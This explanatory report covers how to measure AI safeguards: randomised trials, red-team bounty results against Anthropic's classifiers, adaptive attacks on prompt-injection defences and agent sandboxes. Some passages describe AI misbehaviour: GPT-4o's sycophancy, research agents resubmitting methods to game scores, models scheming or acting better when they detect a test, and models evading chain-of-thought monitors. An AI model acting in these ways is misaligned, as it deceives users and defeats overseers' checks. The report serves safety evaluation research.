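Changing only the safeguard between two trials is harder than it sounds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports a test of fixed rules that check an agent's actions. In a simulated airline, the unprotected agent could cancel a ticket by giving its number. The protected agent also had to supply the customer's identity, so that the system could check who owned the ticket. Six of the airline's 16 tools changed in this way. A difference in the agent's performance could therefore come from the rule or from the extra information the tool requires. Requiring the customer's identity from both agents, but enforcing the rule for only one, would separate the two effects.

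Whether a safeguard appears to help can also depend on the statistic used. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares outcomes with a safety layer off and on. In one comparison, the odds of over-escalation (treating a situation as more urgent than it was) relative to a correct response fell by more than half. But the estimated share of cases with over-escalation rose slightly, from 6.5% to 8.1%, with enough uncertainty that it may have fallen. The odds can fall even if the share rises because correct escalation also became more common. A reader who saw only the odds would think over-escalation had become less common.

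Ablation can also understate the value of safeguards that overlap. Suppose two filters each block the same 95 of 100 harmful requests. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks all 95. Removing both lets all 100 through. A developer who tested only single removals might conclude that neither filter is needed and drop both. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but ten safeguards would require 1,024 tests.

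### Testing many fixes against one another

Researchers can also compare different interventions on the same model, which is more useful for choosing an intervention than testing one against nothing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, every method started from the same small open model and had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so differences in the results came from the methods or from chance.

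The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The results on the *k* benchmarks were combined using a geometric mean, which is the *k*-th root of their product. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. Methods were disqualified if they significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

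A method can score well just because it suits the tests, so the researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000, the same as tossing ten heads in a row. The researchers used the hidden scores to choose methods for two further checks. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and beat the original model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations over several turns. When the agents trained against a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not carry over.

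The comparison with people is much less clear. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. In its summary, Anthropic highlights deception, where the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ones 20%. But the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% is the average of the best methods from each of several runs. According to the same summary, the best automated method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

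The people also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas the agents saw their scores and tried again. Taking the best of about 150 scored attempts inflates the result further. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues do not regard the human comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that people could refine the methods agents find.

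In a separate experiment, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were improving the same kind of Petri score that the researchers reported, so this result has less independent support than those on the small models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice. This is less of a risk for the ten failures than for most problems because benchmarks for them already exist. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The study is good evidence that some of these training methods work better than others on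 tests, but it does not show what they would do for users.

### Random assignment of users

The most reliable way to measure a safeguard's effect on users is usually to decide at random who gets it. Chance then spreads all other differences between people, including ones nobody has thought of, across the two groups, or *arms*. Both arms also experience the same news, holidays and product changes. Companies routinely do this when they A/B test new features.

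Rare harms require large trials. Let *p*₁ be the harm rate without the safeguard and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning that a useless safeguard would seem to have an effect one time in twenty. The other constant, *z*₂, is 0.84 for 80% *power*, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. To detect a fall in harmful replies from 0.10% to 0.05%, the calculation is

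*n* = 7.85 × 0.0014988 / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

An unprotected arm of that size would contain about 47 harmful replies, and the protected arm about 24. The required number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| Harm rate without safeguard | With safeguard | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.01% | 11,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.09% | 1,500,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

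A popular chatbot could reach any of these totals quickly, but grading the replies is a bigger obstacle. If an automated grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, the measured rates become roughly 0.20% and 0.15%, and the trial needs about 110,000 conversations per arm. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If each user has ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed rises from 47,000 to about 68,000 per arm.

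Random assignment can still mislead if people drop out unequally. Suppose a filter annoys people with harmful intentions so much that they leave. If analysts count only the users who stayed to the end, the group with the filter will look safer than if the analysts had followed everyone. Users can also undo the assignment by opening a second account.

Whether it is ethical to withhold the safeguard depends on the harm and on what the developer already knows. In the 47,000-conversation example, users in the unprotected arm would receive about 24 extra harmful replies. That may be acceptable if "harmful" means rude and nobody knows whether the safeguard works. It would be unacceptable if the replies encouraged suicide and the developer already had good reason to think the safeguard would stop them. The developer could then give everyone the existing protection and randomly assign only the proposed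 improvement, with a rule for ending the trial early if one arm does clearly worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A randomised test can support a bad decision even when all its measurements are accurate. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

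OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This case is the reverse of the two overlapping filters, because the harm appeared only when the changes were combined.

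Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests were mostly about malicious users, and none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product, and the results were good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead.

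The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to The Decoder, the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, which found that OpenAI followed the A/B results despite the team's warning. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

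On either account, a larger A/B test would not have helped. Users in the trial probably did like the update, and adding more users would only have confirmed that. The test did not count how often the model endorsed a false belief or a reckless plan, so it could not show that this had become more common. It may also have been too short. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post-mortem, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

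OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also proposed an optional early phase in which volunteers would try some updates and comment on them. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

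### When a careful trial remains inconclusive

A trial may also measure the right outcome but give no answer because that outcome occurs too rarely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They registered the main outcome beforehand, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

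The trial tested whether models help novices but did not test a safeguard, because no arm used the models with their safety classifiers on.

Four people with model access (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models made no difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per arm could detect. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per arm.

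Some other results favoured the group with model access. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but they were selected by attendance after random assignment, and the models may have influenced who stayed. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that model access made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a modest benefit, but the estimate is also compatible with no benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

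The same design could test a safeguard if both arms had the same models and only one had the classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned real users to have a safeguard or go without it and then counted the harm. Companies may well have run such trials privately.

### Introducing a safeguard in random order

Some safeguards are hard to assign user by user. A team that investigates abuse may cover a whole country, and a jailbreak discovered by one user can spread to users with and without the safeguard. The developer can instead introduce the safeguard group by group, in random order, until everyone has it. This is called a *stepped-wedge* design because a chart of which groups have the safeguard at each date looks like a staircase. It is usually less precise than randomly assigning individual users, but it gives much stronger evidence than a before-and-after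 comparison.

Suppose a company introduces a safeguard in six countries, one a week. In the third week, three countries have it and three do not. Comparing these groups in the same week guards against changes that affect every country, such as a new model, while comparing each country with its own past guards against lasting differences between countries. The analysis also has to adjust for the week, because most of the protected weeks come late in the rollout. If harm is falling everywhere for some other reason, an analyst who simply pools the protected and unprotected weeks will credit the safeguard with the decline.

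The number of groups matters more than the number of conversations. Three countries can receive the safeguard in only six different orders, so even the most favourable pattern would occur by chance one time in six, whereas six countries allow 720 orders. If attackers respond to the safeguard by pretending to be in a country that does not have it yet, harm falls in the protected countries and rises in the others, which makes the safeguard seem more effective than it is.

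Since every group eventually receives the safeguard, this design is easiest to defend when the developer could not have protected everyone at once, for example because it still has to train reviewers who speak each language. If the developer could switch the safeguard on everywhere today, and already has good evidence that it prevents serious harm, making the sixth country wait five weeks longer than the first would be hard to justify.

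## What does a red-team trial prove about a safeguard?

Few ordinary users try to defeat a safeguard, so their use reveals little about how well it resists attack. Developers therefore recruit people to attack it in red-team trials. What such a trial proves depends on who the attackers are, how much they can earn, how long they have, what they know about the safeguard, whether they can adapt to it, and what counts as success.

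In principles published in February 2025, the AI Security Institute recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop before it collects any evidence. The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use, documents the evidence that they are sufficient, and plans when to test them again, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The Institute also recommends that third parties gather or check the evidence.

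### Anthropic's first bounty trial

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from several rounds of attack on one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the original design, one classifier read the user's request, and a second read the reply as the model produced it and could stop the reply partway through.

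*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Attackers had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions rather than just one, because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps of making such a weapon.

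About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the filters at least three times. They ranged from university professors and professional testers to newcomers. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

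A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. An answer qualified for payment once it contained half as much relevant detail as the unprotected model would give, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack after that.

In other respects the attackers had more help than a criminal would. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the trial, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would struggle to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

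None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no one answered more than six across all their reports. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so the result also depended on the choice of questions. If one dangerous answer had counted as a break, the same attacks would have produced dozens of breaks.

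The scoring also had weaknesses. The most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grader instead of defeating the filters. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a software error had briefly let text through after the filter flagged it. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error, which is a good reason to test the whole product as well as its parts.

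The main reservation about the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocked every request would withstand any attack, so the trial showed only that determined people could not fully break a very strict filter. Whether a usable filter would resist attacks as well remained untested.

### From the prototype to something usable

The trial had no comparison condition, because nobody spent the same two months attacking a model without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues partly made up for this by running a random tenth of the participants' prompts through several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and a safety-trained one to about 14%. Adding the classifier for requests cut this to 2%, and adding the one for replies cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction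 in harmful answers to these prompts, but the participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, which is probably why even the unprotected model gave so few harmful answers.

Anthropic then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons in the first trial, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

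From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. They tried to clear eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and four participants cleared them all. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

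All four succeeded on the last two days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demonstration, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed. Four successes spread at random over seven days would all fall in the last two less than 1% of the time, so the attackers probably became more likely to succeed during the week. They needed time to work through the levels, and they also had more reason to try after the third day, when Anthropic announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, but the demonstration can't show how much each of these mattered.

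Anthropic pointed out two ways it had made the attackers' task easier. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and fix weaknesses. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic found that running it again would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

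### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on an updated version of the original design and on three replacements. The main change was to have one classifier read the request and the reply together, because a reply can look harmless without the request that produced it. This made the system harder to break but increased the computation needed to run it by half. The researchers then put a small classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal calculations, so it adds almost no computation.

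In these trials, a "high-risk" break answered more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard, and a universal one answered all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, updated | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
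| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses less computing and refuses fewer requests than the original design. Its classifiers need about 3.5% as much computing as the original's. Anthropic measured its refusal rate by running it silently on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 0.05%, which includes any harmful requests it caught, so the share of harmless requests it would wrongly refuse is no higher than that. However, most of the drop from the earlier 0.38% had already happened in the updated original, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

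The evidence that the final version is harder to break is much weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours. If the final version were as easy to break per attempt as the original design, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time, and attackers would fail to find a universal break about 37% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. Anthropic also designed and graded all these trials.

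A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. Bounty hunters found none in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published safeguards have faced much easier tests than Anthropic's. Their developers often tested them against a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program not adapted to the safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these safeguards with attackers who studied each one and changed their approach until something worked. The attackers included programs and people, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. Some of the safeguards were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads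 for its user, such as an email.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded in earlier or fixed tests | Attacks that succeeded on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | almost none | over 80% |

The middle-column figures for the first two safeguards come from fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran, and those for the other two come from the safeguards' developers. For Data Sentinel, the retest figure is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. It did about as well as an unprotected model would have. Against the other eight safeguards, the adaptive attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 safeguards.

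Fixed tests overstate how well a safeguard works. A public collection contains attacks that worked on older models, and the developer has had a chance to see them and may even have trained the safeguard on similar ones. The collection can't include attacks designed for the new safeguard, because it predates that safeguard. The score is also an average over attacks chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker can drop the ones that fail. If a filter stops 98 of 100 known attacks, the attacker can work from the other two, and their success rate may approach 100% even though the filter is no worse than before.

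Testing a safeguard against adaptive attacks isn't enough if the attacks are weak. Data Sentinel's developers had included a few, and their safeguard still failed the retest. The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the safeguard. An automated attacker beat a safeguard called MELON 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full details. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers those details, so that the result doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

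The researchers also held a public competition, in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of cases, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. The participants as a group found weaknesses the search missed, but this doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a particular case, at least one of them would succeed more than 99% of the time.

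The 12 safeguards may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each one could be broken, and deliberately did not measure how much effort it took. Some of their programs could see a filter's suspicion rating for each attempt, which a company can hide from its customers. A company can also ban an account that keeps attacking. The researchers think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results undermine the original claims of near-perfect protection, and the same doubt applies to Anthropic's fall from 86% to 4.4%, which was also measured with prompts prepared in advance.

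### How much does a clean trial rule out?

Suppose a trial finds no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the minimum Anthropic claims for its first trial. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, people who later spent 100,000 hours attacking the same system would find about 100 jailbreaks. That much effort is realistic for a popular product, since 2,000 people spending one hour a week would reach it in a year.

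The same calculation for all three of Anthropic's main rounds gives the following upper limits, at 95% confidence:

| Trial | Hours | Universal breaks | Highest plausible rate | Breaks possible in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty trial | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 100 |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours | 130 |
| Final successor version | 1,736 | 0 | 1 per 580 hours | 170 |

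With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit for the first trial would be about 64 breaks instead of 100. The successor has the loosest limit because people spent the fewest hours attacking it. It may well be the strongest of the three, but its trial alone can't establish that. The demonstration's single break is consistent with the first trial finding none. Even if the systems were identical, a rate of one break per 2,000 hours would produce no breaks in 3,000 hours about 22% of the time.

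The calculation treats every hour as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. This favors the safeguard, because one person may spend forty hours on variations of a bad idea. If we count people instead of hours, zero successes among 183 active participants means that up to 1.6% of similar people might succeed, or about 160 out of 10,000. Attackers can also learn over time, as the last two days of the demonstration suggest, so their later hours may be more likely to succeed than their earlier ones.

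The calculation depends most on the assumption that later attackers will resemble the recruited ones. Anthropic selected people partly for their ethical judgement, and paid them far less than a successful attack might be worth to a criminal group or a government. The experts who broke the two-stage system evidently differed from the bounty hunters who had failed to break it. An attacker can also be a program. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. If a program can do the work, hours of human effort are a poor measure of how long a safeguard will last.

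The calculation also leaves out sharing. Participants in a bounty programme compete for prizes and send their discoveries to the developer. Outside a trial, someone can post a universal jailbreak on a forum, and thousands of people can then use it without doing their own research. The time until the first break therefore matters most. At the highest rate consistent with the first trial's results, 1,000 people working for an hour each could find a break in an afternoon.

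For this reason, the number of times testers break a safeguard is a poor guide to the danger. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it still works during long tasks, how dangerous the help it produces is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The severity of the jailbreak that preceded the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was still in dispute when CNAS wrote the paper.

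### How long does an expert need?

A tester can measure how long a skilled person takes to break a safeguard, instead of counting breaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a published universal jailbreak for biological misuse and apply it. The second took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new attack. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

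If each time comes from a single successful attack, luck could have affected it greatly. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long they have already tried. One success after seven hours would then be compatible with an average time to success of anywhere from about 2 to 275 hours. But if the two systems were equally strong, a gap of 40 times or more in favour of the newer one would occur only about 2% of the time. The newer system was therefore probably harder to break, though perhaps not 40 times as hard.

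Strong protection in one area does not imply strong protection elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

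More recent results are no more reassuring. In April 2026, the Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the update worked. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the Institute broke Claude Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

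These times aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's thousands of hours. The Institute's specialists work full-time on breaking safeguards, while Anthropic's total adds up the efforts of many people, most of whom never came close to succeeding. By their finders' own account, the four universal jailbreaks against the updated original design took 27 hours each on average, but that figure leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. The shortest times matter most to a developer worried about expert attackers, while one worried about amateurs can reasonably give more weight to the total.

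### Can a breakable safeguard still be useful?

Defenders of a safeguard can accept all of this and reply that it is still worth having even if an expert can break it. It can make attacks slower and more expensive, discourage less committed attackers, and give the developer time to notice an attack.

Sharma and colleagues support the reply with a simple model of a project with many sequential steps. They assume that at each step an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, a figure based on their most successful participant, and partial information otherwise. If partial information were useless and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it is least convincing for an attacker who can ask again after a failure or who already knows how to do the hard steps.

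Breaking a safeguard may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two kinds of jailbreak. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But the wide gap between the two suggests that other jailbreaks might reduce accuracy less. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

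The value of extra time depends on how quickly the developer detects and fixes each jailbreak. Suppose attackers together spend 200 hours a day on a system that takes an average of 1,000 hours to break. They would find a working jailbreak about five days after each repair. If the developer detects and fixes each one in one day, attackers have a working jailbreak about 17% of the time. If this takes ten days, they have one about 67% of the time. A quick repair is more useful against someone who needs continuous help, for example to run a hacking campaign, than against someone who only needs to copy a set of instructions once.

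Several kinds of evidence would support the defenders' case. Equally skilled attackers, randomly assigned to the old or new safeguard, should take substantially longer to break the new one. The developer should also show how often its monitoring detects an attack before it succeeds, and how long repairs take. Anthropic's demonstration left this out by design, so a useful follow-up would let the company respond normally while a new group tries to break in. Outside testers should then attack the repaired system, a step the Institute could not complete for GPT-5.5. Finally, the developer needs evidence about how long real attackers persist. A seven-hour delay may be enough to stop a curious teenager, but Clymer and colleagues count only projects that last more than two weeks in their safety case.

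The time gained also has a limit that no single developer controls. The Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but malicious users cannot easily get it, so governments and companies can prepare. The buffer ends when someone releases a comparable model with weak safeguards or downloadable weights. The Institute estimated in its report that the most capable open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

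## Do results from a sandbox hold in real use?

Red-team trials mostly test what output an attacker can get from a model. An agent can also cause damage itself, by deleting files or breaking into a computer, so developers test agents in sandboxes, where mistakes shouldn't hurt anyone. The results are useful for judging a safeguard only if agents behave roughly the same way outside the sandbox.

### How a sandbox works

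Most sandboxes for agents combine four things:

- The agent runs on an isolated machine, often a *virtual machine*, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. Testers can delete it after each run.
- Simulated services replace real ones. An agent might manage an invented email account, or attack a *cyber range*, a practice network that imitates a company's.
- Network restrictions limit what the agent can reach outside the sandbox. The strictest option is to have no internet connection at all.
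- Logs record what the agent does, and staff or monitoring software can use them to stop a run.

It is hard to make a test both realistic and contained. Real hackers can download tools, so a test without internet access may understate how much an agent could help them. But an agent with internet access can reach real people. Tests of ordinary office work have the same problem, because an agent may use its tools hundreds of times on files and websites that keep changing. As Williams and colleagues point out, recreating those changing files and websites can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict.

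One compromise is to have a second language model write the replies that the tools would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice the difference.

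An agent can also work out who runs its sandbox. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. An agent that can tell it is on a safety institute's computers can probably also tell that it is being tested.

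### Training against covert behaviour

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, sandbox results will overstate how well they behave in use. This is a particular problem when testing safety training, because the training may lower the rate of bad behaviour that testers see either by teaching a model to behave well or by teaching it to recognise tests.

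OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in a September 2025 study. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid *covert actions*, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The models learned to read and reason about a short list of rules before acting, which forbade covert actions and strategic deception and required the model to report violations. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments that different people had built, using different methods from those used for the training tasks.

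After the training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also recognised tests more often. OpenAI gives no figure for this increase in its announcement, but says that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also raises its awareness of being tested.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, although the edits don't show how much.

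Suppose the training only made o3 better at recognising tests, and that o3 never acts covertly once it recognises one. To cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise the test in about 97% of the runs in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. If recognising a test only halved the chance of a covert action, recognition alone could not have brought the rate below 6.5%. So the training probably did some good, unless o3 was almost perfect at recognising tests.

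The researchers also used conversations that resemble ordinary use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a 97% reduction for o3 in the artificial environments. OpenAI warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller in the realistic conversations. Still, 55% is a better starting point than 97% for a developer trying to predict the benefit to users.

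Editing the chain of thought is informative only if models write down the reasoning that determines what they do. OpenAI has since reported that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, mostly in tests where it had told them to try. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced test results for current models, and they recommend studying it now, while researchers can still observe it directly.

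### Tests made from real conversations

*Production evaluations* are tests built from records of real use, so they contain fewer artificial details for a model to recognise. OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model writes the next reply in an old conversation, is one example. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness in real conversations, in replayed ones, and in two kinds of conventional safety test:

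| | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

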